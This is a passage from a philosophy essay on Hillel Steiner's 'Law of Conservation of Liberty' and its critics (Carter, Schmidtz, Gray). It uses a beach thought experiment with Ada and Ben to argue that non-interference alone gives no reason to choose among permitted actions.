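*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* reports that Steiner holds the total amount of liberty constant, which he calls the "Law of Conservation of Liberty". On this view, when Ada gives up her rock, Ben gains as much liberty as she loses, so trying to reduce interference might seem pointless. Gray (1990), in *Aggregation and Distribution of Freedom*, calls this the zero sum view and explains that people who hold it can try to distribute freedom fairly but can't hope to increase it.

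Schmidt objects that if one person breaks another's legs, the victim can no longer walk around, and overall freedom seems to decrease. Steiner might reply that other people can now use the paths without the victim there, but it would be a strange coincidence if their gain always matched the victim's loss. But Schmidt's example assumes that freedom is the ability to do things, which is his theory and not Steiner's.

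An example from the political philosopher Ian Carter avoids that assumption. In it, a room has ten spaces, each big enough for one person. If two people divide the room with a wall, each is free to use five spaces. If they share the whole room, each can use any space except the one the other is in, so each has nine. Sharing gives them a total of eighteen instead of ten.

Steiner could say that this counts the empty spaces twice, because two people can't both step into the same one. He held that the tennis players Boris Becker and John McEnroe could not both have been free to win the 1990 Wimbledon title. Schmidtz replies that both can be free to concede a match, even when they can't both concede it. Each is free to concede as long as the other doesn't prevent him. By the same reasoning, two people can both be free to use an empty space.

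If Carter is right, Ada leaves Ben more room by sharing the beach than by fencing off half and staying in it. But even if Steiner is right, she can interfere with Ben less by getting off her rock. He gains some liberty, and she interferes with no one by giving up some of her own. Steiner's law applies only to liberty, so at most it casts doubt on the table's count of options. The loss in fish can still fall, because Ben's lungs make smoke much worse for him than for anyone else.

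### Choosing among permitted actions

Suppose Ada has settled on a measure. One fine morning she could mend her nets, walk to the headland or arrange pebbles, and none of these would bother anyone. If *I(a)* is how much an action *a* interferes with others, and *t* is the most she may interfere, she may do anything for which

*I(a) ≤ t*

All three actions stay within the limit, and a rule that only forbids actions gives her no reason to prefer one of them. She could choose whichever interferes least, but always doing so would lead her back to doing as little as possible. Walking wears down the path and mending uses up twine, so lying in a corner that nobody wants would interfere less than either.

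Ada can still act when her options would interfere equally with others. She could toss a shell to decide, just as a shopper picks either of two identical tins of soup. But if she tossed it every few minutes, she would dig half a bean trench and then leave to count gulls. If she tossed it once and stuck with the result, perhaps growing beans all summer, she would have an aim other than non-interference.

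She could also just follow her appetites, eating when she is hungry without thinking it matters whether she eats. She could live quite well this way as long as her meals bothered nobody. But she would be acting from hunger, and non-interference would only rule some actions out. If cooking a meal sent a little smoke towards Ben, she would have nothing to weigh against it.

One might reply that it is unfair to expect a principle of non-interference to settle which action a person should choose. Schmidtz compares rights, as Steiner understands them, to rights of way on the road. Drivers give way to each other without deciding whose destination matters more. If they had to stop at every junction and defend their plans, they would get home late and might find it undignified. Steiner's compossible rights would be like a highway code that never gave two drivers the right of way at once, and such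 a code has content even though it doesn't determine where people go.

This is a good defence of non-interference as one value among others. It works for Ben, who wants to grow beans and catch fish and only needs to know how to do so without getting in Ada's way. Lester likewise thinks people can adopt a principle of liberty in order to live together, while each ranks some other principle higher. But this defence doesn't help Ada, who has no other goal, because a rule about how to pursue goals gives her no reason to act.

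Choosing traffic rules also depends on people having places to go. Planners set speed limits because they weigh accidents against journeys. If they cared only about preventing collisions, they would close every road. Similarly, when Ada sets *t*, she needs a reason to allow more interference than the least she can manage. The usual reason is that people have things they want to do.
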